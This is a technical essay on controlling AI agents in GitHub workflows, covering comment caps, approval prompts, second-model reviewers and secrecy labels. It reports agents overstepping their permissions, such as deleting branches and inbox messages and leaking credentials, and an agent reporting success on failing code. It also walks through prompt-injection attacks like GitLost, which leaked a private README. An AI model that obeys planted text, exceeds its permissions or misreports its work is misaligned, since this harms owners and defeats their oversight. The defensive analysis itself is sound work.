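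References to other issues leave a similar gap. When a comment includes an issue's number, GitHub adds an entry to that issue's timeline. The software allows all such references by default, so one comment containing a hundred issue numbers could add entries to a hundred timelines. An owner can disable the references or restrict them to chosen repositories.

The May version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) limits a comment to 65,536 characters, ten mentions and 50 links. The software must check these limits while the agent is still running, so the agent can shorten the comment and try again. It must check them again in the job that posts the comment, in case somebody has altered the file in between.

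The software opens pull requests as drafts unless the owner chooses otherwise, and it limits each change to 4 MB by default. If a change touches a protected file, the owner can have the software open an issue for review instead of a pull request.

An owner can also set the scan to warn about a threat instead of stopping the workflow. The software then posts suspicious comments with a visible caution and a threat label. It opens a new pull request instead of changing an existing one directly. It refuses operations that have no text to attach a warning to, such as closing an issue or adding a label. This setting preserves some useful work after a false alarm, but it also publishes some harmful text that the scan correctly flagged.

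None of these steps checks whether a comment is true or appropriate, so outdated advice or an install command for a harmful package would get through as ordinary text. GitHub lists the remaining risk that an agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

The software makes that review easier. It normally ends each post with a link to the run that produced it, and it adds a hidden marker naming the workflow. An owner who discovers that the agent has been giving bad advice for a week can search for the marker to find every comment that needs correcting.

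### Controls on repeated runs

An agent that posts one comment per run can still flood a project if it runs often enough. GitHub doesn't let a job use its token to start further runs. This rule also covers the triage agent's staged comments, unless the owner has the writing job post them with a separately created token.

The rule applies only to Actions. An outside review service could presumably still respond to the triage agent's comment, and its reply would come from its own account and count as a new event. If the owner has set the agent to run when someone comments, the two could keep replying to each other.

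GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes several further limits:

- Only one agent job runs at a time for each engine, meaning the coding agent that a workflow uses, such as Copilot. This applies across all of a repository's agentic workflows.
- The agent has 20 minutes to finish by default. Other jobs in the workflow can take up to six hours.
- If an agent assigns work to other agents, the software waits ten seconds between assignments. It waits five seconds between requests to start other workflows. Owners can't turn these delays off.
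- An owner can limit how often each user may start a workflow, to between one and ten runs in a period of up to three hours.

The delays spread out a burst of assignments but don't reduce the number of agents. Assigning five agents takes about 40 seconds instead of happening at once.

The cap on how many agents or workflows a run may start has a much larger effect, because a cap of one prevents exponential growth. Each run can still start one successor, so the chain can continue, but people have far longer to notice it. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about the default cap for starting workflows. The rate-limiting page lists a default of one, but a summary table on the reference page lists three, which would allow exponential growth. Owners who use this feature should set the cap explicitly.

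The per-user limit is off until the owner sets it. Once it is on, a check at the start of each run counts the user's recent runs and cancels the new one if there have been too many. Users with write access or higher are exempt unless the owner removes the exemption. The limit should also slow a loop between the agent and an outside review service, as long as the service's account lacks write access.

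Other settings reduce the clutter from agents that post regularly:

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Replace older comments | Edits the workflow's latest comment on the issue instead of adding one |
| Hide older comments | Collapses the workflow's earlier comments before posting a new one |
| Close older issues | Closes up to ten earlier issues from the same workflow |
| Group by day | Adds later reports to the day's first issue as comments |
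| Reject duplicate titles | Drops a new issue whose title matches, or nearly matches, an existing one |

All five are off by default. Replacing comments suits a status report, where only the latest version matters, but it would be a bad choice for a conversation because it removes what people were replying to. A drawback of grouping by day is that the comments it adds don't count towards the cap on issues.

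A search for existing posts can also fail when two runs search at the same moment, as happened with Bob's duplicate review requests. The agent jobs run one at a time by default, but GitHub's *Concurrency Control* explains that the writing jobs don't. An owner can make them run one at a time too, so that the second job finds what the first one posted.

### Why a cap per run is not a total cap

In the May version of the specification, the caps are "per-run (NOT global across runs)" and runs don't coordinate with one another, because GitHub wanted to avoid the complexity of a shared count. The total number of comments therefore depends mainly on how many runs people can start and how many the project can process.

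Suppose the triage developer allows one comment per run and five runs per user per hour, as in the example in GitHub's documentation. If 200 accounts each open five issues in an hour, they request 200 × 5 × 1 = 1,000 comments without exceeding either limit.

Far fewer comments would appear, because the agent jobs take turns. If each job takes two minutes, 30 can finish in an hour, so at most 30 comments appear. More generally, suppose *u* accounts can each start *r* runs an hour, each run can post *c* comments, and *p* agent jobs of *m* minutes each can run at once. The most comments that can appear in an hour is then

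*c* × min(*u* × *r*, 60*p* / *m*).

With the same 200 accounts and two-minute jobs, changing the other settings gives these results:

| Comments per run | Agent jobs at once | Comments requested per hour | Most that can appear per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 3 | 3,000 | 270 |
| 1 | No limit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These figures assume that the owner has turned on the per-user limit, that none of the 200 accounts has write access, and that every run posts the maximum number of comments. They also assume that another run is always waiting and that no other workflow is using the same engine. Two minutes is fast for a triage run, and at four minutes the total in the first row would fall to 15 comments. These totals exclude the status comments from GitHub's software.

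The limit of 30 in the first row comes entirely from the rule that agent jobs run one at a time. GitHub introduced that rule to save computing resources, and an owner may have good reasons to relax it. GitHub's guide to automated maintenance suggests running three triage jobs in parallel so that people who report issues get answers sooner. That change triples the number of comments a crowd could trigger.

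The 970 runs that don't finish cause a different problem. GitHub's *Control the concurrency of workflows and jobs* explains that only one job can normally wait at a time, and that each new job cancels the one already waiting. An honest reporter whose issue arrives during the rush will probably get no answer. People relying on the project's other agents might not get one either, if those agents use the same engine.

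Since May, Actions has also offered a longer queue that holds up to 100 jobs or runs (GitHub, 2026). If the developer used it for the agent job, fewer honest reports would be lost. But at 30 jobs an hour, a full queue would take three hours and 20 minutes to clear, so the agent would still be commenting long after the rush had ended.

Thirty comments an hour is 720 a day, which is still too many for a volunteer to handle. GitHub advises owners to set how often the agent runs based on how much time they have for review. It says that maintainers who found the default frequency too high reduced it instead of turning the automation off, though it doesn't say how many did so. The closest thing to a total cap is a daily spending limit, since the software won't start the agent once the budget has run out. But a cheaper model would allow more comments within the same budget.

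The 200 accounts have also opened 1,000 issues, which would trouble the maintainers much more than 30 replies. No limit on the project's own agent can reduce the number of these issues.

### Limits set by the receiving project

Staged writes restrict an agent only if its owner uses them. A stranger's agent posts from the stranger's account, so maintainers have to restrict what outside accounts can do in the project.

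In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open source programs, lists the settings available in 2026. Maintainers can let only collaborators open pull requests, or turn pull requests off entirely. They can also temporarily limit what certain users may do in a public repository, which suits a sudden rush.

Letting only collaborators open pull requests would have stopped nearly all of the flagged pull requests at the Python package click, assuming few came from collaborators. But other users could still open issues, and a flood of issues would keep the triage agent busy.

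GitHub was also considering two other measures. One would let a project require every pull request to be linked to an existing issue. This would make people discuss a change before writing it, but an agent can easily open an issue first, so the project might receive two posts instead of one. The other would use automated triage to compare pull requests with the project's guidelines and show maintainers the most promising ones. That could save maintainers a lot of reading, but if a language model does the sorting, some strangers will write their pull requests to influence its ranking.

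GitHub's rate limits restrict how many requests an account can make in a given time. They protect GitHub's servers, and they may slow an agent down without stopping it. When a request is refused because of a rate limit, the writing job waits one minute and retries, then does the same after two more minutes and after another four. It reports an error only if the last attempt fails. Retrying is sensible for a project's own agent, which shouldn't lose a useful comment because GitHub was busy. An outside agent can also retry, so the limit may only spread its comments over a longer period. A refusal can even cause extra comments if a script misreads it, as Bob's did.

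Many projects besides Matplotlib have written rules about agents' contributions. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, are moving to invitation-only contributions and want a discussion before anyone submits code. A rule in a contributor guide works only if the agent's operator reads it and cares, but some projects enforce theirs with software. Vouch, an experimental system by Mitchell Hashimoto, lets people participate only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them.

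Vouching usefully shows whether somebody the project trusts will answer for a contributor, but not who or what wrote the code. A vouched contributor can hand the work to an agent and post the result under their own name, as the lead at the financial startup often did. That may be acceptable if the contributor checks the work and answers questions, since reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues cared more about those two things than about AI authorship.

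### The cost to newcomers

The main objection to these limits is that they also block honest newcomers. A filter has little to distinguish a first-time contributor from a newly created agent account, because neither has a history with the project. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors who act in good faith.

Open source has faced this trade-off before. When projects ran on mailing lists, a contributor had to subscribe, learn the customs and format each change correctly. Wolf points out that this effort filtered out people with little interest in the project but also excluded others who could have helped. Projects deliberately lowered the barrier with pull requests and lists of good first issues. Invitation-only rules raise it again and favour people who already know a maintainer.

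GitHub's first reply is that the controls are optional and configurable, so a project that gets a hundred bad pull requests a week can choose differently from one that gets two. This doesn't help a newcomer who wants to contribute to the project that gets a hundred.

Projects can also teach newcomers what a useful contribution looks like. Python's community offers contributor guides, mentoring and clearly marked starting points. The community behind Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, provides detailed documentation and training for contributors. This should help people who want to do good work, including those who use agents. It won't deter someone who is collecting contributions for a CV, and mentoring takes up the time of maintainers who already have too little.

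Projects could also give newcomers ways to earn trust without submitting code. WordPress credits people for writing, testing, reproducing bugs and helping other users, and GitHub wants to make such work more visible to maintainers. A newcomer could then become known to a project that doesn't accept pull requests from strangers. But agents can do some of this work too, so projects that simply counted helpful comments would soon reward the accounts that post the most.

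Leaving a project completely open also hurts newcomers. Their first pull request may wait behind hundreds of poor ones, or a tired maintainer may close it after a glance. For an overwhelmed project, a temporary limit with an easy way to request an invitation is probably fairer than staying completely open or shutting newcomers out. GitHub gives no figures on how many newcomers its restrictions have turned away, so maintainers have little evidence for deciding how strict to be.

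## Rules told to the model, approvals by people and limits enforced by software

The triage developer could try to limit the agent to one comment per run without staged writes. The developer could add "post no more than one comment" to the agent's instructions, or have the harness request approval for each comment before it appears. Both are easier to set up than a separate job that counts requests, but only the separate job is an enforced limit, meaning one that holds whatever the model outputs.

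### One comment per run, required in three ways

An instruction is part of the text the model reads. No software checks whether the agent follows it.

With an approval prompt, the harness pauses before posting each comment and shows the request to a person. Software enforces the pause, but the person decides whether to allow the comment, so the limit depends on how carefully they read the request.

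With a staged write, the writing job applies the cap. The table shows how each method handles an attempt to post a second comment.

| Why the agent tries to post again | Instruction | Approval prompt | Job that enforces the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It forgets that it has already answered | The comment appears | A person may notice, if the prompt shows the earlier comment | The job refuses |
| A stranger's issue tells it to comment everywhere | The outcome depends on whether the model resists | The outcome depends on whether the person reads the request | The job refuses |
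| It decides that another reporter needs the same answer | The comment appears if the agent thinks the case is an exception | The person may well agree, because the comment looks helpful | The job refuses, even if the comment would have helped |

GitHub's job would refuse the first comment too, because it rejects the whole batch.

A requirement to get approval can also be only an instruction to the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. No software made it wait for the researcher's approval.

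GitHub Agentic Workflows has an approval setting that software enforces. GitHub lists it among the options for a workflow's triggers, so a person appears to approve the whole run before the agent has written anything. An owner who turned it on for triage would have to approve a run for every new issue. In its specification for staged writes, GitHub rejects manual approval as a general solution because it creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation.

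### The argument for enforced limits

The case for putting limits outside the model has four premises:

1. A model can make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead it.
2. A rule in the model's instructions works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it.
3. The rule can therefore fail at the same moment as the model, which is when the owner most needs it.
4. Some rules have to hold even then.

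It follows that software outside the model has to enforce those rules.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists incidents from the company's own use of its agents. One agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes the incidents to overeager agents rather than to any outsider.

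The second and third premises are strongest when the model has no reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an internal security exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach would have prevented the theft regardless of who wrote the prompt.

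These premises show only that an owner can't count on an instruction in every case. Instructions can still help. A model that misreads a bug report may still follow an instruction to post only once, and the best current models resist most planted instructions.

The fourth premise depends on which failures the owner can tolerate. A second comment is a nuisance that a maintainer can delete, so an instruction that works in 99% of runs may be good enough. A published token or comments on 400 issues would be much worse, so the owner has more reason to enforce a limit in software.

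Software limits can fail too. Anthropic reports that standard isolation tools held up across its products, while a proxy it built itself let data out. Someone could also raise the cap. GitHub's tool checks a fingerprint of the workflow's settings before each run to detect tampering, but the check doesn't help if an attacker controls the repository that the settings come from. Capable agents have sometimes worked around restrictions during tests.

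### A rules file compared with a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of a written rule with an enforced one. Dhuri wrote a one-page rules file for coding agents and built a gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. In the tests with the gate, three agents ran with their usual permission prompts off and encountered tempting but forbidden options, such as an old route marked "do not use" that would have completed the job.

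The agents tried to cross a boundary in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In another 45 runs with no gate and a file that contained no relevant rules, forbidden requests reached the service in seven.

This is good evidence that the gate worked, but it is little evidence of whether the rules file did. Attempts were too rare to compare, and an error in Dhuri's script meant the agents never faced these boundaries with the rules file but without the gate. The gate's task was also easy, because Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance.

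The study gives clearer evidence that different models interpret the same written rule differently. For ordinary coding tasks, the file contained one rule to do exactly what each task specified and another to require an identifier for any request that a caller might repeat, so that the same payment, for example, couldn't go through twice. Codex CLI applied the second rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't specified it. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the scores of the other three agents changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported success although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

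Codex's interpretation was defensible because the file also had a rule to interpret ambiguous requirements as strictly as possible. Clearer wording would probably have prevented the problem. But an owner who changes models may not discover that the new one interprets an old rule differently until the work goes wrong.

### How often people approve what agents ask

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in March 2026, and the rate had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

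People who approve most requests may still be reading them. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

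The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall during a session, because the stakes were low from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two imaginary safeguards for the same agent. One asks a person about five actions, and the person reads each request. The other asks about hundreds of harmless actions and gives worse protection, because by the time a malicious action appears, the person approves it out of habit.

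Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of those in current products show a raw command on one line. Such a prompt could show the triage developer the text of a comment but not that the agent had already posted one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

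Many developers skip some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Saved approvals can also cause harm, as when Claude Code stored passwords in them.

Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan compared three approval systems in a study of 113 people without professional software experience. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as purchases and emails, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task.

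That group let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions, or about 60%, and had personally approved 133 of them. The group that approved every action individually let through a share about 20 percentage points lower. Some participants may have liked what the agent proposed, which would make their approval reasonable, but approval would still be a poor way to keep an agent within its original task.

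### Using a sandbox to reduce the number of prompts

Limits enforced by software can make approvals more useful by reducing how many are needed. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts which folders commands can change and which servers they can contact. The agent needs permission only to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

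The sandbox needs to restrict both network and file access. Without the network restriction, an agent could send out login keys it could read. Without the file restriction, it could change files outside the sandbox and use them to get network access.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives similar advice for Codex. If too many ordinary actions need review, it recommends adjusting the boundary first, for example by letting the agent write to one more temporary folder, instead of training the reviewer to keep approving harmless requests.

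### Approval by a second model

Both companies also let a second model answer the remaining requests. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, has been the default in Claude Code on most of the company's subscription plans since August 2026.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. The second model reviews most other actions, based on the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive web pages or command output either, which keeps most planted text away from it.

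In the first stage of the review, a quick check blocks anything that looks risky. In the second, the model reasons more carefully about the blocked actions. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

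In OpenAI's system, a second model reviews actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The second model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer method in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

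Published miss rates vary enormously with the test:

| Tested by | Actions that the second model should have stopped | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Invented prompt-injection attacks | 0.7% |
| Anthropic | Invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| OpenAI | Invented cases of overeager behaviour | 9.7% |
| Anthropic | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | 17% |
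| Ji and colleagues | Actions beyond the intended scope of deliberately vague tasks | 81% |

The last figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code's auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. When the agent couldn't find the right command, it often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Even among the actions it did review, the second model missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

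Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has also since strengthened the system, whose miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. But vague requests are common, and the triage agent's instruction to "investigate" bugs is one of them.

For a tired user, the second model is probably an improvement. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

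A second model is separate from the agent, so it doesn't automatically share the agent's mistakes. But it still has to interpret each request and can be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues say that people misled OpenAI's reviewer during testing and that it should not be treated as a guarantee of security. Ordinary software is a better choice for enforcing the one-comment cap because counting comments requires no interpretation.

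In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user for help after the second model refuses three times in a row or 20 times in total. With no user present, it ends the run.

### GitHub's approvals for issue changes

In July 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced approvals for agents that sort issues. An agent can suggest a change, such as a new label, and leave it in a panel on the issue for a person to accept or decline. The agent also gives a reason for each change and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. By default, only high-confidence changes take effect without review.

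GitHub describes these approvals as "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can make a change directly instead of suggesting it. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* tells owners to use permissions to control what an agent may do.

The confidence ratings have a similar weakness, because the agent assigns them itself. An agent working as intended will probably give an uncertain label a low rating, and a maintainer can then check it. An agent misled by a false bug report may give a mistake a high rating, and a manipulated one could rate every change as high.

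These approvals cover labels, issue types, other fields, assignees and closing an issue. They don't cover comments, so the triage developer couldn't use them to stop a second comment. They are still useful for GitHub's stated purpose of helping maintainers spend their time on the changes most likely to be wrong.

### Objections to relying on enforced limits

Enforced limits work best on things that software can count or compare, such as the number of comments, the destination of a request or the scope of a token. They can't determine whether a comment is useful or a source is sound, so they do little about unreliable sources, the first of GitHub's three worries. The agent, a second model or a person still has to judge the content.

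Tight rules also block legitimate work. Every agent that Davidovich and colleagues tested completed fewer tasks under a strict policy, and a cap of one comment stops an agent from answering two people who report the same bug. Many developers bypass permission prompts, and people may also switch off a limit that interferes too often.

A third objection is that an agent does most of its work within its limits, where only its own judgement matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents can respect every permission boundary and still go beyond their task. Better training makes this less common without blocking any legitimate work.

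Suppose the triage agent ignores the one-comment rule in 1 run out of 1,000, and comments on all 400 open issues when it does. Over 1,000 runs, that averages 399 unwanted comments. Training that makes this failure a tenth as common reduces the average to about 40, while an enforced cap reduces it to zero. If the agent also gives a wrong answer in 5% of runs, that adds about 50 bad comments per 1,000 runs. The cap prevents none of these, but a better model might prevent half.

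Training and enforced limits therefore reduce different parts of an agent's risk. Anthropic describes that risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that training has steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown as agents have gained abilities and access. On this view, an owner who installs a better model and gives it broader permissions may have fewer but more serious incidents.

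## When separate permissions combine into a leak

An agent can stay within the limits set by a read-only token, a trust filter and a comment cap and still publish private code, because none of them checks what the agent has read against where it is about to post. In July 2026, Noma Security demonstrated this on GitHub Agentic Workflows, in an attack it named GitLost.

### The GitLost test

In *GitLost*, Noma's research lead Sasi Levi describes a workflow much like the triage example. When an issue was assigned, the workflow read its title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

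The attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository. The issue looked like a routine request from a sales executive but contained instructions for the agent. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow without any employee having to read it. The agent then fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the attack also targeted a third repository, which had no README to leak.

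GitHub had guardrails against this, and Levi tried several variations before the model complied. The published evidence is a successful run in what appear to be Noma's own test repositories. It shows that the leak was possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

### The limits that held

The leak fitted inside most of GitHub's default limits:

| Limit | How the leak stayed within it |
|---|---|
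| Read-only access | The agent changed nothing in the private repository |
| One comment per run | The agent posted one comment |
| Comments only on the issue that started the run | The comment went on that issue |
| Tokens kept outside the agent's container | The agent used the token's access without needing a copy |
| Firewall against unlisted sites | The text left through GitHub itself |

In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi points out that the attacker didn't need stolen credentials or write access to anything private. Secret scanning would not have helped much, because an ordinary README contains no token to detect.

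Capping the number of comments does not limit what they reveal. GitHub's specification allows 65,536 characters in a comment, or about 1,600 lines of code at 40 characters a line, which is enough for a whole component of a small program. An attacker who wanted more could open another issue.

In the GitLost workflow, software controlled whether the agent could read the private file and whether it could comment. Only the model's refusal could stop it from posting the file's contents in a comment, and that protection failed. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes this reliance on the model as the underlying weakness of such systems. Traditional security assumes that code enforces the boundary between trusted and untrusted parties, but part of that boundary now depends on how the agent behaves.

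### Design flaw or misconfiguration

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Levi thinks the root cause is that the system doesn't strictly separate the operator's instructions from untrusted text. The owner of such a workflow may have had a good reason to grant each permission, but a stranger could still combine them.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead attributes the leak to the owner's poor setup of the workflow. This view is well supported. GitHub notes that an agentic workflow can read other private repositories only if its author adds a token with access to them. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ likewise blames connecting an agent to "too many repos, or overly broad tokens". Noma's own recommendations include giving agents the fewest permissions they need and restricting what they can post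 publicly, and a workflow's owner can do both.

GitHub also says in its security documentation that splitting a workflow into stages does not protect against permissions that someone set incorrectly when creating a credential or configuring the workflow.

But the product made the mistake easy. An owner can restrict which repositories the agent's GitHub tools may read, for example to public ones only, but according to GitHub, the default is every repository the token can access. So an owner who adds a broad token for one task gives the agent all of that access unless they also change this setting. The tool also did not check whether text from a private repository was about to appear in a public comment.

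GitHub already knew about both parts of the problem. In March, it had warned that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. In mid-2026, GitHub Next acknowledged that its trust filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The owner is responsible for the broad token, but the missing check is a design flaw.

Noma reported the problem to GitHub privately and published its findings with the company's knowledge. It also proposed a note in GitHub's documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it by the time The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* was published. *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to questions from the news site The Register.

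The Next Web also reports Noma's view that no code fix exists. Noma is probably right about prompt injection itself, for the reasons David C gave, but too pessimistic about the leak. Ordinary software can block the publication of private material even when the model has followed a stranger's instruction.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

GitLost fits a pattern that the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had described a year earlier. Willison warned against giving an agent three things at once:

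- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

A stranger can use prompt injection to try to direct all of the agent's tools. One tool may find private data and another may send it out. Each tool may be safe on its own, so checking them one at a time can miss the danger.

Willison was suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep looking for the other 5%. Vendors usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do that for every combination of tools that users assemble themselves, so Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three properties.

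Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an earlier attack involving GitHub's MCP server, the program that gives agents access to GitHub. A planted public issue led an agent to reveal the names of a user's private repositories in a new pull request. The user had only asked the agent to look at the project's issues. In GitLost, the user didn't have to ask for anything, because an event in the repository started the agent automatically.

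The untrusted text can also be a web page. Willison's collection of posts about the trifecta includes PromptArmor's demonstration of an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity. A poisoned integration guide made the agent collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser. A documentation agent that reads the open web faces the same danger even if it never reads an issue.

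In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule called the "Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should act only with supervision, such as a person's approval.

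Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changes as well as communication. Deleting a file counts, for example, even though it sends no data to an attacker. Meta also allows all three properties under supervision, whereas Willison tells users to avoid the combination.

GitHub Agentic Workflows can provide that supervision. An owner can add a job that pauses after the threat scan until a chosen reviewer approves, and GitHub enforces the pause before anything appears in public. A reviewer who recognised the private README would have stopped GitLost. But the triage developer would have to read every answer before it was posted, and people who approve many harmless requests become less careful.

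### Removing one property from the triage agent

The original triage agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' issues, its read token gives it access to the owner's private repositories, and it comments in public. The table shows which failures remain when the developer removes one property and changes nothing else, assuming the agent already has no access to the model key.

| Version of the agent | A stranger makes it publish private code | It publishes private code unprompted | It gives false information | It posts too many comments |
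|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| No untrusted input: it reads only maintainers' text | Prevented, unless an attacker takes over a maintainer's account | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| No private data: its token opens only the public project | Prevented | Prevented | Possible | Possible |
| No way out: it writes only to a private report and has no web access | Prevented | Prevented | Possible, but only the owner sees it | Prevented |

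For this agent, removing the private data is the best choice. The agent can still answer strangers, and most questions about a public library shouldn't need private code. It couldn't explain a bug caused by a private component, but it could pass that report to the owner.

Removing untrusted input defeats the purpose of a triage agent. It also leaves the second column unchanged, because an agent can disclose private material without an attacker. Together AI's agent committed a credential to a public repository without anyone manipulating it, and other agents published internal screenshots to help a reviewer. In both cases, access to private data and a way to publish it were enough. The trifecta describes how an outsider steals data, so it doesn't cover accidental leaks like these.

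Removing the agent's permission to post in issues protects the private code only if its web tools are removed too, since they can also send data out. Somebody then has to copy the useful answers into the issues.

Letting an agent send out a very small amount of information may be acceptable. Suppose the agent can't comment and must choose exactly one label from a list of eight on each run. The choice carries at most three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. At eight bits a character, leaking a 1,000-character README would take at least 2,667 runs, but a 20-character password would take only 54. The restriction makes bulk theft of code impractical but protects short secrets less well.

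The developer could also divide the work between two agents so that neither has all three properties. One would read and answer strangers' reports, with access only to the public project. The other would search the private repositories, read only material from maintainers and write only to a private report.

This works only if the developer keeps the agents' inputs separate. If the first agent copies a stranger's instructions into its answer and the second trusts that answer, the instructions can still reach the private repositories. GitHub's trust levels rank recognised bots as approved, so the developer should check how the filter ranks the first agent's comments.

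### Failures that need no private data

False information and comment floods remain possible in most rows of the table because they don't depend on secrets. A flood can also happen without a hostile instruction, as Bob's repeated review requests showed. When a stranger does cause a flood, the agent needs only untrusted input and the ability to change things, which are two of Meta's properties. The Rule of Two permits that combination, so an owner who follows it still needs a comment cap and a way to check the agent's sources.

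The rule also ignores how much damage each property could do. Access to one private file counts the same as access to every repository a company owns, and permission to post one comment counts the same as permission to publish a release. The rule is a quick way to find a dangerous combination, but the owner still has to narrow the remaining permissions.

### How secrecy labels would have stopped the comment

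Removing a property restricts the agent for the whole run. With secrecy labels, the agent could keep all three properties and be blocked only from publishing private text. The write rule in GitHub's design lets an agent write only to places that have all of the agent's own secrecy tags.

Applied to GitLost, the rule would have worked as follows:

1. The agent reads the public issue, which has no secrecy tag. The software allows this.
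2. The agent reads the private README. The software allows this too, because the agent carries the private repository's tag.
3. The agent requests a public comment. The issue lacks the private repository's tag, so the software refuses.

A label depends on where the data came from and stays the same however the agent rewrites it, so the software, unlike a secret scanner, would not have to recognise the README's text. The comment would not appear even if the model obeyed the stranger completely.

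How much the tag restricts the agent depends on when the agent acquires it. Under GitHub Next's read rule, the agent carries the tag from the start, so it could never comment on a public issue, even in a run where it opened nothing private. The triage developer would have to choose during setup whether the agent can read private content or answer publicly, which amounts to removing one of the three properties.

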